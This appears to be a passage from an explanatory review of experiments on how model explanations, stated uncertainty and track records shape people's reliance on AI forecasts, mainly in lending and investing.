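The researchers inferred from investors' lending decisions how much weight they gave each trait. Investors who saw only predictions gave every trait less weight while they had the model, presumably because the prediction replaced some of their own assessment. The charts moved investors' weights closer to the model's. They raised the weight on competitiveness, which the model treated as strong evidence against repayment, by 240%, and the weight on patience, which counted in a borrower's favour, by 95%. They lowered the weight on agreeableness by 45%. Investors had relied on agreeableness most, but the model hardly used it.

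After the model was removed, investors who had seen only its predictions went back to judging borrowers much as they had at the start. Those who had seen the explanatory charts still gave competitiveness 149% more weight and patience 59% more, in line with what they already believed about those traits. Their weight on agreeableness, where the model had contradicted their beliefs, returned to roughly its old level.

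Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it supports one's existing view. The game alone can't establish that, because the traits that fitted investors' views also had the longest bars, and people may remember long bars better than short ones.

The table shows how often investors made the choice that earned them more.

| | Alone, before | With the model | Alone, afterwards |
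|---|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Saw predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, investors who had seen the charts refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for those who had seen only the prediction. They apparently treated the long red bar for competitiveness as a reason to overrule the prediction, which already took competitiveness into account. In fact, 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, almost the same as the 79.8% of everyone else. Lending to one of them returned 15.5 units on average (0.774 × 20), while refusing returned 10. The explanations made investors even warier of competitive people, whom they already trusted too little.

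At these repayment rates, an investor who lent to everybody would have been right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 69% for the model. Knowing that most borrowers repay would have helped investors more than the charts' ten bars, which showed only which traits counted for and against a borrower. If most borrowers in the game had defaulted, the same extra suspicion might have made investors money.

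### Estate agents and Green voters

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Its participants were 153 German property professionals with an average of almost 14 years in the industry. In the main task, they estimated the asking price per square metre of eight flats in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in the city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They did this with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and the number of euros that each feature had contributed. Before and after the task, they used sliders to state how many euros each feature added to the price or took off it.

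The professionals who saw explanations changed their stated beliefs about what drives prices by €299 on average. Those who saw only predictions changed theirs by €165, no more than those who had no help (€166), so seeing predictions alone had no measurable effect on these beliefs.

How far the professionals changed their beliefs depended on whether the explanation matched their existing view of the direction of an effect, for instance that a balcony adds to the price. The next table, calculated from the researchers' regressions, shows how much higher a professional's later belief was for every extra €100 that the explanation attributed to a feature.

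| | Explanation agreed on the direction | Explanation disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident beliefs | €45 | €34 |
| More confident beliefs | €45 | €15 |

The gap in the first row could be chance, while the gap in the second is statistically significant. Confident and unconfident people learned equally from explanations that agreed with them, but confident people largely ignored those that didn't.

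Bauer and colleagues argue that this is a bias because someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with what she already believed. That is true only if she knows how reliable the model is. If she doesn't, and an explanation contradicts something she has good reason to believe, she can sensibly conclude that the model is worse than she had thought. The participants never learned the true prices, so they couldn't check whether the model was right. Whether they were wrong to stick to their beliefs depends on whether they had good reason to be confident in them.

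Their last task was to price a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany, without help. The model had no data from Chemnitz, and the best predictors of prices there are quite different. In the explanations for the western cities, a high share of Green voters had added about €652 and a low share had taken off about €613, a gap of €1,265. Professionals who had seen those explanations priced the Chemnitz flat at €6,092 on average in a district with many Green voters and €3,140 in one with few, a gap of €2,952. Among those who had worked without help before, the gap was €479.

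So they applied the pattern to a market where they had no evidence for it, and more than doubled its size. These averages are imprecise, because each person priced only one Chemnitz flat and only 59 people had seen explanations. The increase for districts with many Green voters was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also found no significant difference in the accuracy of the Chemnitz estimates, so the experiment shows that people can apply a lesson too widely, but not that doing so cost anyone money.

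### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how a complicated thing works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in a lending task. They asked 107 crowd workers to imagine being private lenders on an online platform and to work out how a model predicted the risk of default. The workers first saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predictions but no explanations. They then saw a similar table that shaded each fact red or blue according to how much it had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

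Participants rated their understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 4.33 after seeing the predictions alone and 4.75 after exploring the explanations. They then had to predict the model's output in a test of eight questions and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, they lowered their rating to 3.64, which was below their rating before they saw any explanation.

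The workers had learned something, since their wrong answers also tended to be closer to the right ones than guesses would have been. But everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so Chromik and colleagues couldn't tell how much of that learning the explanations had produced. Most of the workers' overconfidence was also there before they saw the explanations. After a few minutes with a table of predictions without explanations, the average worker rated her understanding at 4, which meant she thought she understood the relative importance of the inputs.

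Writing down how the model worked had little effect on the crowd workers' ratings. In a parallel moderated study of 40 people, it lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. The moderated participants spent almost 11 minutes writing, compared with under 7 for the crowd workers, so the exercise may help only people who put effort into it.

Later work suggests that a clear explanation can make the problem worse. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easiest when they understood what was stated but misread what was left unspecified. For example, a customer who reads that earnings growth counted for 60% of a forecast may understand that sentence but also infer, without support, that faster growth always raises the forecast. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) argues that users aren't solely to blame for such errors, because explanations often omit what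 people need to interpret them.

Confidence can also rise without lasting learning. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), an image-classification experiment outside finance, explanations made people less uncertain and improved their performance while they had the AI's help, but did not notably improve their long-term knowledge.

Many researchers still rely on users' own ratings, which can overstate or understate how well people understand a model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding and trust higher when a chart of a model's workings came with a written explanation from a language model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which explanations improved people's tested understanding without making them feel that they understood more. In the FCA experiment, by contrast, the groups that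 felt more confident about disagreeing with a lender caught fewer of its mistakes.

### When an explanation makes people less sure of themselves

Besides being overconfident about the model, people can overrate their own ability at the task, and here an explanation may help. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the lending game, tested this in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025). In one experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted asking prices. In another, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans from private lenders. For each case, participants stated how confident they were, then either made the prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI. They didn't see the AI's answer until the end.

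Some participants first received a global explanation, with charts showing how each input affected the AI's predictions in general. Their confidence matched their performance better than it did for participants who received no explanation. They also delegated to the AI more often and chose better when to delegate. The benefit appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own. For example, if a loan officer has always ignored whether an applicant is a new client and learns that the AI gives this great weight, she may reasonably wonder how well she judges new clients.

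This is one of the clearest signs that describing a model's logic can improve calibrated reliance. It seems to conflict with the lending game, where people clung to their views when the model disagreed, but von Zahn and colleagues found no change in how participants approached the task, only that they had become more modest and no more skilled. Participants also couldn't use one part of an explanation to overrule a prediction, because they had to decide whether to delegate before seeing it. The global explanation may have helped too, since it showed the model's logic as a whole and not as separate cases from which people could remember the ones they liked.

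There is a risk even here. A professional who rightly ignored whether a client is new would also lose confidence on learning that the AI disagreed, and would then hand over cases she should have kept.

### What friends have bought

Investors also learn from each other, and an explanation may change how much they do. In 2026, researchers in China reported two online experiments with 400 people who had recently invested in funds or shares. In the first, 240 of them saw a screenshot of an imaginary investment platform that recommended a fund. Half saw that three of their friends had bought it. Independently, half saw an explanation that the fund suited their risk tolerance and time horizon, along with its past return and volatility, while the others saw only the words "smart recommendation". Everyone then rated their willingness to invest on a seven-point scale.

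| | No friends shown | Three friends had invested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.85 | 5.09 | 1.24 |
| Explanation | 4.21 | 5.02 | 0.81 |

The researchers concluded that explaining the algorithm reduced the influence of friends by about 35%, from 1.24 points to 0.81. But the explanation hardly affected people who saw that their friends had invested. It mainly made the fund more attractive to people who had no friends to copy, possibly because it contained good news about the fund, including a return of 12.3% a year, rather than because it described the algorithm.

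The statistical evidence for the reduction of 0.43 points is also weaker than reported. The researchers give a p-value of 0.028, but with 60 people in each group, their standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.30 points and a p-value of about 0.16.

In the second experiment, with 160 people, the researchers asked how far participants felt that the decision was their own. They attributed about a third of the reduction to this feeling of autonomy. The estimated effect through autonomy was only 0.03 points, and the researchers measured autonomy but did not vary it, so people who liked the fund may have felt freer about choosing it. Nobody invested money in either experiment. Among the 68 people with the highest financial literacy in the first experiment, the explanation made no detectable difference to the influence of friends. Even if the effect is real, it would be an improvement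 only where the algorithm is a better guide than the friends.

### When a borrowed belief is worth having

An explanation can teach people a real pattern that a model has found and they had missed. In both of Bauer and colleagues' experiments, predictions without explanations failed to do this. Users can then apply the pattern where they have no model to help them, but they will also apply a false one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment outside finance in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task even when they later did it alone.

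In markets, a pattern can also be true when someone learns it and false a few years later. Suppose Ana's app explains that it has put some of her money into bonds because, in its data, bonds have tended to rise when shares fall. She had thought her workplace pension, which is all in shares, was well diversified, but she now moves part of it into bonds. The explanation has made her pension safer for as long as the pattern lasts. Then inflation jumps, and shares and bonds start to fall together. The firm can refit its model to the new data and change the portfolio it manages, but it can't change her pension. The app's next explanation will contradict what Ana now believes, and if she has grown as confident as the estate agents were, she may give it little weight.

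## Does stating the model's uncertainty help people weigh its forecast?

Ana might have been less sure of her new belief about bonds if the app had also shown how likely its forecast was to be wrong. A firm can state its model's uncertainty as a percentage, a range or a phrase such as "fairly confident". These statements often change how much people rely on a forecast, but they help people weigh it only if they are accurate and people understand what the uncertainty is about.

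### Market risk and model error

"Uncertainty" can refer to forecast risk, which is how widely the outcome may vary even if the model is right, or to the reliability of the model itself. Suppose Ana's app forecasts a return of 6% over the next year with a standard deviation of 20%. If returns follow a normal distribution, 80% of them fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, so the 80% interval runs from about −20% to +32%. A return of zero is 0.3 standard deviations below the forecast, so the chance of a loss is 38%.

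These figures are correct only if the average return is 6% and the standard deviation is 20%. If the true standard deviation is 30%, the same range will contain the return only 61% of the time. If the true average is zero, the chance of loss is 50%. Ana couldn't detect either mistake by looking at the range.

Allowing for errors in the model would widen the firm's range surprisingly little. Suppose a fund's returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one model typically misjudges the average return by 2 points and another by 10. Variances add, so the total standard deviations are √(20² + 2²) = 20.1 and √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 points. The first model's 80% interval runs from −20% to +32% and the second's from −23% to +35%. Few customers would notice the difference, although the first model is far better at distinguishing promising funds from poor ones.

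The general formula for the best weight on advice shows why this matters. Ana's forecast and the model's both miss by the same market shock, plus whatever each of them gets wrong about the average return. If she typically misjudges the average by a points and the model by b points, and these misjudgements are independent, the shock cancels out and the best weight on the model is

w* = a² ÷ (a² + b²)

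With a = 8 and b = 4, the best weight is 0.8, whether the market typically moves by 5 points a year or by 40. Forecast risk should therefore affect how much Ana invests, while the model's reliability should affect how much she trusts its forecast. If she confuses the two, she may distrust a good model in a volatile market or trust a poor one in a calm market.

### Checking a stated probability

A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the forecasts it makes at 70% should come true. An analyst can check this by grouping forecasts by their stated probability and counting how many in each group came true. For 80% intervals, the analyst checks whether about 80% of outcomes fell inside them.

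An investor needs many forecasts to check whether a model's stated uncertainty is accurate. With 100 independent forecasts at 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046, so a calibrated model could easily be right anywhere from 61% to 79% of the time. With ten independent yearly forecasts, an app whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of outcomes still has a 17% chance of getting eight or more right. Testing many funds at once helps less than their number suggests, because a crash pushes most of them out of their ranges together.

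A calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. If a fund rises in 62% of years, an app that shows "62% chance of a gain" every year is calibrated, but it doesn't help Ana tell good years from bad ones. A confidence score can help her decide when to override the model only if the score tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

### Confidence in each prediction

In two experiments published in 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked participants to use facts about a person, such as education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. When participants saw the model's confidence in each prediction, their trust in the model better matched how likely it was to be right, but their final decisions did not become more accurate.

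Both results can be true because the people and the model performed about equally well on their own. Suppose a model is right in 90% of its 60 high-confidence cases and 55% of its 40 low-confidence cases, for a total of 54 + 22 = 76 correct answers. A user follows it in the high-confidence cases and decides the rest herself. The total stays at 76 if she is also right in 55% of the low-confidence cases, and rises to 82 if she is right in 70% of them. Knowing when to doubt the model improves her decisions only if she knows something that makes her more accurate than the model in those cases.

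A loan reviewer with a detailed file may well know something that justifies replacing a doubtful forecast with her own. An investor with a doubtful forecast for a share fund usually doesn't, so the sensible response may be to invest less rather than substitute her own forecast.

### Ranges around a forecast

Giving a range might also change people's opinion of the adviser, since they could see it as honesty about an unpredictable world or as an admission of ignorance. Results from the largest set of experiments slightly favour the first interpretation.

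Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 people, who earned bonuses for accuracy. In ten of the studies, sports fans predicted results of upcoming games, such as the total points in an American football game. They then saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 points, usually from a statistical model. Some also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people chose whether their own forecast or the adviser's would count towards their bonus after seeing the advice.

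The range made people slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast in nine of the ten sports studies, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The average increase was about 3 percentage points. In the one sports study that measured how much weight people gave the advice, that weight rose by 3 to 4 points. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that, apart from any effect of the adviser's honesty, people may also use the range to check their own guess, and may be drawn to the adviser's number if their guess falls outside it.

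In one study, adding a range to forecasts made baseball fans more inclined to follow them, whether the fans received well-calibrated forecasts or random ones. The random forecasts seem to have carried the same "90%" margin of nine hits as the well-calibrated ones, so their ranges were presumably too narrow. The extra reliance helped fans who received the well-calibrated forecasts, which were more accurate than their own, and hurt those who received the random ones, which were not.

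In earlier studies, published in 2018, the same pair found that people thought as well of an adviser who was "X% confident" as of one who simply stated what would happen. People thought less of advice that a team would "probably" win, but followed it as often as advice without the hedge. Confident wording can also persuade people, as it seems to have done with the lemonade sellers who read "90 percent certainty".

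Giving forecasts as ranges seemed to discourage investment in a study by Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2020), which asked people how much they would invest in companies with different growth forecasts. People invested more when the forecast was a single figure than when it was a range, particularly if the range was wide or included a possible loss. Making them aware that performance varies and growth isn't guaranteed did not remove this preference, but experiencing gaps between expected and actual growth did.

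Batteux and colleagues argue that people associate a single figure with certainty and so feel more confident. This fits the idea that a range signals weakness but doesn't prove it, because the investors were deciding how much money to risk, while the sports fans only had to choose whose number to use. An investor who learns that a loss is possible may reasonably invest less while fully believing the forecast. The result still gives firms a reason to leave ranges out, since their customers may invest more without them.

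People also have expectations about how precise a forecast should be. Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, argue that investors first judge whether a single figure or a range suits what is being forecast. They found that firms with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give ranges in 11 years of company earnings forecasts. An investor who knows how unpredictable share returns are might therefore find a single figure such as "6%" less credible than a range.

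A narrow range can still be a poor sign of knowledge. The trade publication CFO describes an analysis of forecasts from almost 3,000 companies over seven years. Managers who missed their earnings forecast narrowed the next year's range by about three cents a share on average. The researchers found that this precision generally did not come from special insight and looked more like an attempt to manage impressions.

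In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, Leffrang and Müller (2025) review earlier experiments on such forecasts and call the evidence on showing users uncertainty inconclusive. In a small test of nurse-scheduling software, participants felt less confident in their decisions when the demand forecast came with a display of its uncertainty (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). Lower confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because a planner who sees only one number may be too sure of it.

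### Separating the range from confidence in the forecast

A firm could state forecast risk separately from the reliability of its model. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, tested a version of this outside finance, in three preregistered experiments with 923 people. Participants played an electricity grid operator who could cut the power when strong winds might start a fire. They saw a chart with a range for the wind speed over the next hour and, in most cases, how confident the forecasters were in the forecast.

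A correct decision earned 5 cents. Cutting the power always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in dangerous wind cost 10. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, leaving the power on is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p cents on average and cutting it is worth 5p − 2. The two are equal at p = 0.35, so participants should have cut the power whenever the chance was above 35%.

In the first experiment, with 296 people, a note that confidence was low made participants more likely to cut the power when the chart implied a 25% chance of dangerous wind, but less likely when it implied a 50% or 75% chance. A note that confidence was high had little effect on their decisions.

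People acted as if a doubtful forecast were closer to 50%. That could justify more caution when the forecast was 25%, but it couldn't justify leaving the power on at 75%, because even a 50% chance is well above the threshold. In this game, the outcomes matched the percentages in the charts, so people who let the note change a correct decision lowered their expected winnings. In real life, the note could contain useful information, but users would still need to know how to use it. If Ana's app forecasts 10% with low confidence and her own guess is 4%, she should stay closer to 4%, but the low confidence doesn't by itself mean that the fund will do badly.

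### Chatbots that express doubt

A statistical model can calculate a range for its forecast, whereas a chatbot may express uncertainty in words. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tended to sound fluent and confident and could not reliably express uncertainty. Users may therefore assume that a fluent answer is accurate.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated how accurate the language models' answers were, especially when the explanations were longer. When the researchers matched the wording to the models' internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence here that verbal hedges can help people decide when to doubt a model, and the hedges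 helped because they varied with the model's chance of being right.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have worked less well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared showing a language model's uncertainty about individual tokens (words or parts of words), the whole answer, or relations within the answer. When people saw uncertainty for individual tokens, they agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at detecting its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. When people saw uncertainty about relations within the answer, they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

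A customer who reads the same general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", under every forecast has no more reason to doubt one forecast than another. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health questions, warnings about risk lowered people's trust in language models. But people who saw the warnings were about as confident in deciding whether to rely on the answers as people who saw none (p = 0.227).

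### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when a model misstates its accuracy. Their 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

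| Average stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Advice adopted | Gain in users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Confidence scores strongly affected how far people relied on the adviser, so misstating confidence by 10 points in either direction reduced the benefit of having an adviser by around 40% or more. By the researchers' measures, overconfidence raised the rate of following wrong advice from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence raised the rate of rejecting correct advice from 73% to 83%.

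Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that it was miscalibrated. Over 20 answers, even a careful person who learned every result would struggle to tell an AI that is 70% accurate from one that is 80% accurate. The first gets 14 right on average and the second 16, but luck typically moves either count by about 2.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on every practice answer and on the AI's overall performance. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often. But they also rejected correct advice more often, and their final results did not significantly improve.

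Participants' average rating of trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Participants seem to have concluded that the AI was worse at the task. In principle, they could have kept using it and corrected its confidence scores, for example by subtracting 10 points from each score if the AI overstated its confidence by 10. The experiment combined the warning about overconfidence with feedback, so it can't show which of them caused the distrust.

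### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Some investment services ask several AI advisers for a forecast and present their agreement as a sign of confidence. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, used iPulse AI, a platform developed by the company he founded, to test whether this is justified. He compared 928 forecasts for 232 assets, mostly shares, with price changes over roughly the following three months. Each forecast averaged the predictions of seven "advisers", all versions of Google's Gemini model set up to reason in different ways. He did not study how users reacted.

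Agreement among the advisers at first seemed an excellent guide to forecast accuracy. The next table divides the forecasts into four equal groups by how much the advisers disagreed, and compares each group's average error with the average error from predicting no change in price.

| Disagreement between advisers | Advisers' average error | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
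| Second quarter | 13.1 points | 13.1 points |
| Third quarter | 16.1 points | 15.8 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 points | 21.2 points |

The advisers' errors doubled as disagreement rose, but so did the errors of the rule that ignored them. The advisers tended to agree on assets whose prices moved little, and almost any forecast for such an asset will be close. Agreement was therefore mainly a sign of low forecast risk and did not show that the advisers knew more about those assets. Overall, they did no better than predicting no change (15.2 points of error against 15.0).

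Past volatility, which anyone can calculate from a price history, was a better guide than agreement to which forecasts would be close. Forecasts for the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility had an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the most agreement. This advantage almost vanished when Ramdowar left out the earliest of the four batches of forecasts, so it may not last.

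Agreement among the advisers on whether a price would rise or fall was an equally unreliable sign that the forecast was right. When at least six of the seven agreed, the direction of their average forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But if the platform had followed the majority's direction instead of the average, it would have been right 54% of the time when fewer than six agreed, eliminating the apparent benefit of agreement.

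These results cover one platform and four overlapping periods in 2026, and Ramdowar planned the analysis after a first look at the data. The advisers also tended to forecast small price changes, so their errors could never differ much from those of predicting no change. Agreement may still have a small benefit. But if Ana's app reported that seven AI advisers agreed about a fund, she would probably learn that the fund's price was fairly stable, and she would have little evidence that the advisers were right. The firm would also need to check how often actual returns had fallen within the spread of the seven forecasts before presenting it as an 80% range.

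## Does showing a track record help people judge a model?

Comparing a model's past forecasts with what happened is the surest way to check whether its stated confidence is justified. People respond to such a record, and in one experiment it helped them tell a good model from a bad one once they also knew their own accuracy. For market forecasts, however, an honest record is usually too short to be strong evidence of accuracy, and a firm can produce an impressive one by choosing what to show.

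### Accurate compared with whom?

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, showed 288 students at Osaka University a year of share prices for an unnamed American company and asked them to predict the price 30 days later. After ten forecasts, each for a different share, the students saw an algorithm's forecasts for the same shares and gave their final answers. In one task they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, and in another they could enter any number. They earned up to 1,200 yen for accuracy.

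The researchers built a good algorithm, which missed by 4.9% on average, and a bad one, which missed by 18.4%. Some students read the average error of the algorithm they were given. Some groups also practised on ten other shares first, then saw their own errors, either alone or beside the algorithm's. The table shows how far the students moved towards the algorithm's forecast when they could enter any number, and how often they chose it when they had to pick one forecast.

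| What students knew | Free adjustment: good algorithm | Free adjustment: bad algorithm | Forced choice: good algorithm | Forced choice: bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's average error | 52% | 47% | 62% | 48% |
| That, and their own practice errors | 44% | 17% | 48% | 20% |
| That, and both sets of practice errors | 48% | 17% | 55% | 28% |

When students could adjust freely, those who knew only the algorithm's average error gave the good and bad algorithms almost the same weight. Someone who has never forecast a share price may expect to do even worse than the bad algorithm, whose average error was 18.4%. The students' own forecasts were off by about 8%. Once they knew this, the difference in weight between the two algorithms grew from 5 percentage points to 26. This is good evidence that a track record can help people calibrate their reliance on a model, at least when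 they are deciding how much to rely on it in general.

Students who learned their own accuracy still relied on the bad algorithm too much, and their final forecasts were worse than their first ones. They gave the algorithm almost exactly the weight that would have been best if their errors had been independent of its errors, about 8.1² ÷ (8.1² + 18.4²) = 0.16. This probably made their forecasts worse because the same unexpected price movements caused errors in both the students' and the algorithm's forecasts. If the correlation between those errors was 0.5, the students should have given the bad algorithm no weight.

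Practice also made students choose the good algorithm less often, even though it had shown them that the algorithm was better. Tse and colleagues suggest that the students had expected to do worse than 8%. If so, practice gave them a good reason to trust themselves more. They may have trusted themselves too much, but relying more on the good algorithm would not have significantly improved their forecasts.

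The last row of the table shows that a short track record can mislead people. Over the ten practice shares, the bad algorithm happened to miss by only 10.1%. Students who saw those results chose it 28% of the time, compared with 20% for students who had only the long-run figure. The long-run figure came from a much larger test and was the better guide to the algorithm's general accuracy.

### One result, and a page of results

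In *Algorithm aversion?*, Daschner and Obermaier (2022) tested how people react to a single result, using a task outside finance. They showed 389 people at a German university, with a median age of 22, a chart of 14 weeks of product demand and asked them to forecast the next week. Participants then saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a colleague, and could revise their forecasts. They learned how far off they and the adviser had been, then repeated the task for a second country. The only reward was a place in a draw for three €50 vouchers.

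The researchers set the adviser's error at 5.4%, 10.7% or 15.1%, which was smaller than, about equal to or larger than the participants' own error. These are the results for the algorithm.

| Algorithm's error | Weight on advice before the result | Weight on advice after | Willingness to depend on it before (1–7) | Willingness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 4.77 | 5.18 |
| 10.7% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 4.84 | 4.27 |
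| 15.1% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 4.89 | 3.42 |

One bad forecast cut the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice by more than a third, while one very good forecast had no detectable effect on it. Willingness to depend on the algorithm fell by 1.47 points after the bad forecast and rose by 0.41 after the good one. But the bad forecast was also further from what participants expected. Those who stated an expectation beforehand thought the algorithm would miss by 8.5% on average. The good forecast's error was about 3 percentage points smaller than that, and the bad forecast's was almost 7 percentage points larger. Some of the imbalance would therefore be expected even if people responded to good and bad surprises in the same way.

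The middle row shows why researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately. After the algorithm missed by 10.7%, participants' trust in it (their belief that it was competent, honest and acting in their interest) fell from 5.09 to 3.65, yet they gave its advice about the same weight as before. When a colleague made the same error, participants reduced the weight they gave the colleague's advice from 0.44 to 0.28. Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite, though the difference between the two changes in weight was only borderline significant (p = 0.050).

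A longer track record isn't necessarily easier to use. In *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, You, Yang and Li (2022) ran five experiments that gave people identical advice from an algorithm or a human. People mostly trusted and followed the algorithm more. A summary of the algorithm's prediction errors did not weaken this preference or the extra trust behind it. A more elaborate presentation of its performance did weaken the preference, plausibly because it took more mental effort to absorb. The preference was also weaker among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

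The finding supports using a short summary if the firm's goal is to keep customers following the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the summary helped anyone judge the advice.

### Choosing an investment manager by results

Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, had young adults act as investors who could tie their pay to the results of either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns but had no strong preference about which of the two earned them. After a mistake, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human manager. They moved to the algorithm more slowly because they couldn't separate skill from luck when judging the two.

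Another experiment also found little general preference for humans. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (2021), participants decided in each round whether to invest with human or algorithmic fund managers whose returns followed almost identical sequences. Forty-five people invested less often with the algorithms, 46 invested more often and 12 showed no difference. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandoned a better model after seeing it err, but these results make it harder to apply that finding to investing. Investors may already expect any manager to have bad years.

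People may also be too impressed by good track records. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, studied this with human experts, but the same mechanism should apply to a model. In their experiment, 589 people in the UK could either choose among lotteries for real money or pay to copy one of five earlier participants. Each earlier participant's earnings depended heavily on coin tosses and on which of their choices the researchers had happened to pay out, and the researchers told people that earnings were a very noisy sign of skill. A separate rating showed how good each earlier participant's decisions had been.

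When people saw earnings without quality ratings, they mostly copied the two highest earners, both of whom had low ratings. Hardly anyone chose those two when the ratings were shown without earnings. When people saw everything, the most popular choice was still the top earner, who had made £8.50 by taking large risks and choosing badly, and whom about 30% of those who delegated chose. The ratings helped less when people also saw earnings, which were larger and more exciting numbers but much less informative.

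The wording of advice can matter too. Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan (2025), in *Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making*, combined an experiment on 334 people with an analysis of how they described using a robo-advisor's advice. People tended to rely on the robo-advisor, but how much depended on information about its performance and on whether it framed its advice as gains or losses. Responding to performance information may be sensible, but responding to the framing is harder to defend when the facts are the same. For example, saying that a fund rose in 62 years out of 100 gives the same information as saying that it failed to rise in 38.

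### How little a short record tells

Suppose Ana's app predicts each week whether her fund will rise or fall, and is right 53% of the time in the long run. She wants to distinguish it from a coin toss. A standard approach is to choose a pass mark that a coin would reach only 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test), and to collect enough forecasts that the real model would reach it 80% of the time (80% power). The number of independent forecasts required is approximately

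n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) ÷ (0.53 − 0.5)]² ≈ 1,715

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. At one forecast a week, that takes 33 years.

| Model's true accuracy | Independent forecasts needed | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | about 1,715 | 33 years |
| 55% | about 620 | 12 years |
| 60% | about 150 | 3 years |
| 70% | about 37 | 9 months |

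The number rises so steeply because it varies with the inverse square of the model's advantage. Halving the advantage makes the required record about four times as long.

Experiments can make learning from experience look easier than it is. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (2021), people spent 40 rounds predicting whether a share price would rise or fall, with feedback and payment, and became less averse to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Forty rounds are just about enough to recognise that such an algorithm does better than guessing, but an investor using a model of realistic accuracy would need decades of results.

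Over a year of 52 weekly forecasts, a model with 53% accuracy would get fewer right than a coin toss about a third of the time. Even a very good year is weak evidence of skill. Suppose Ana thinks her app is equally likely to have 53% accuracy or to be no better than a coin toss, and it then gets 31 of 52 forecasts right, or 60%. The 53% model is only 1.06³¹ × 0.94²¹ ≈ 1.7 times as likely as the coin to produce that result, so she should raise her estimate that the app has any skill from 50% to about 62%. An investor who moves all her savings after such a year, or deletes the app after a bad one, is mostly reacting to luck.

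Comparing the model with a coin flip also sets too low a standard. If the fund rises in 55% of weeks, an app that predicts a rise every week will be right more often than the model with 53% accuracy.

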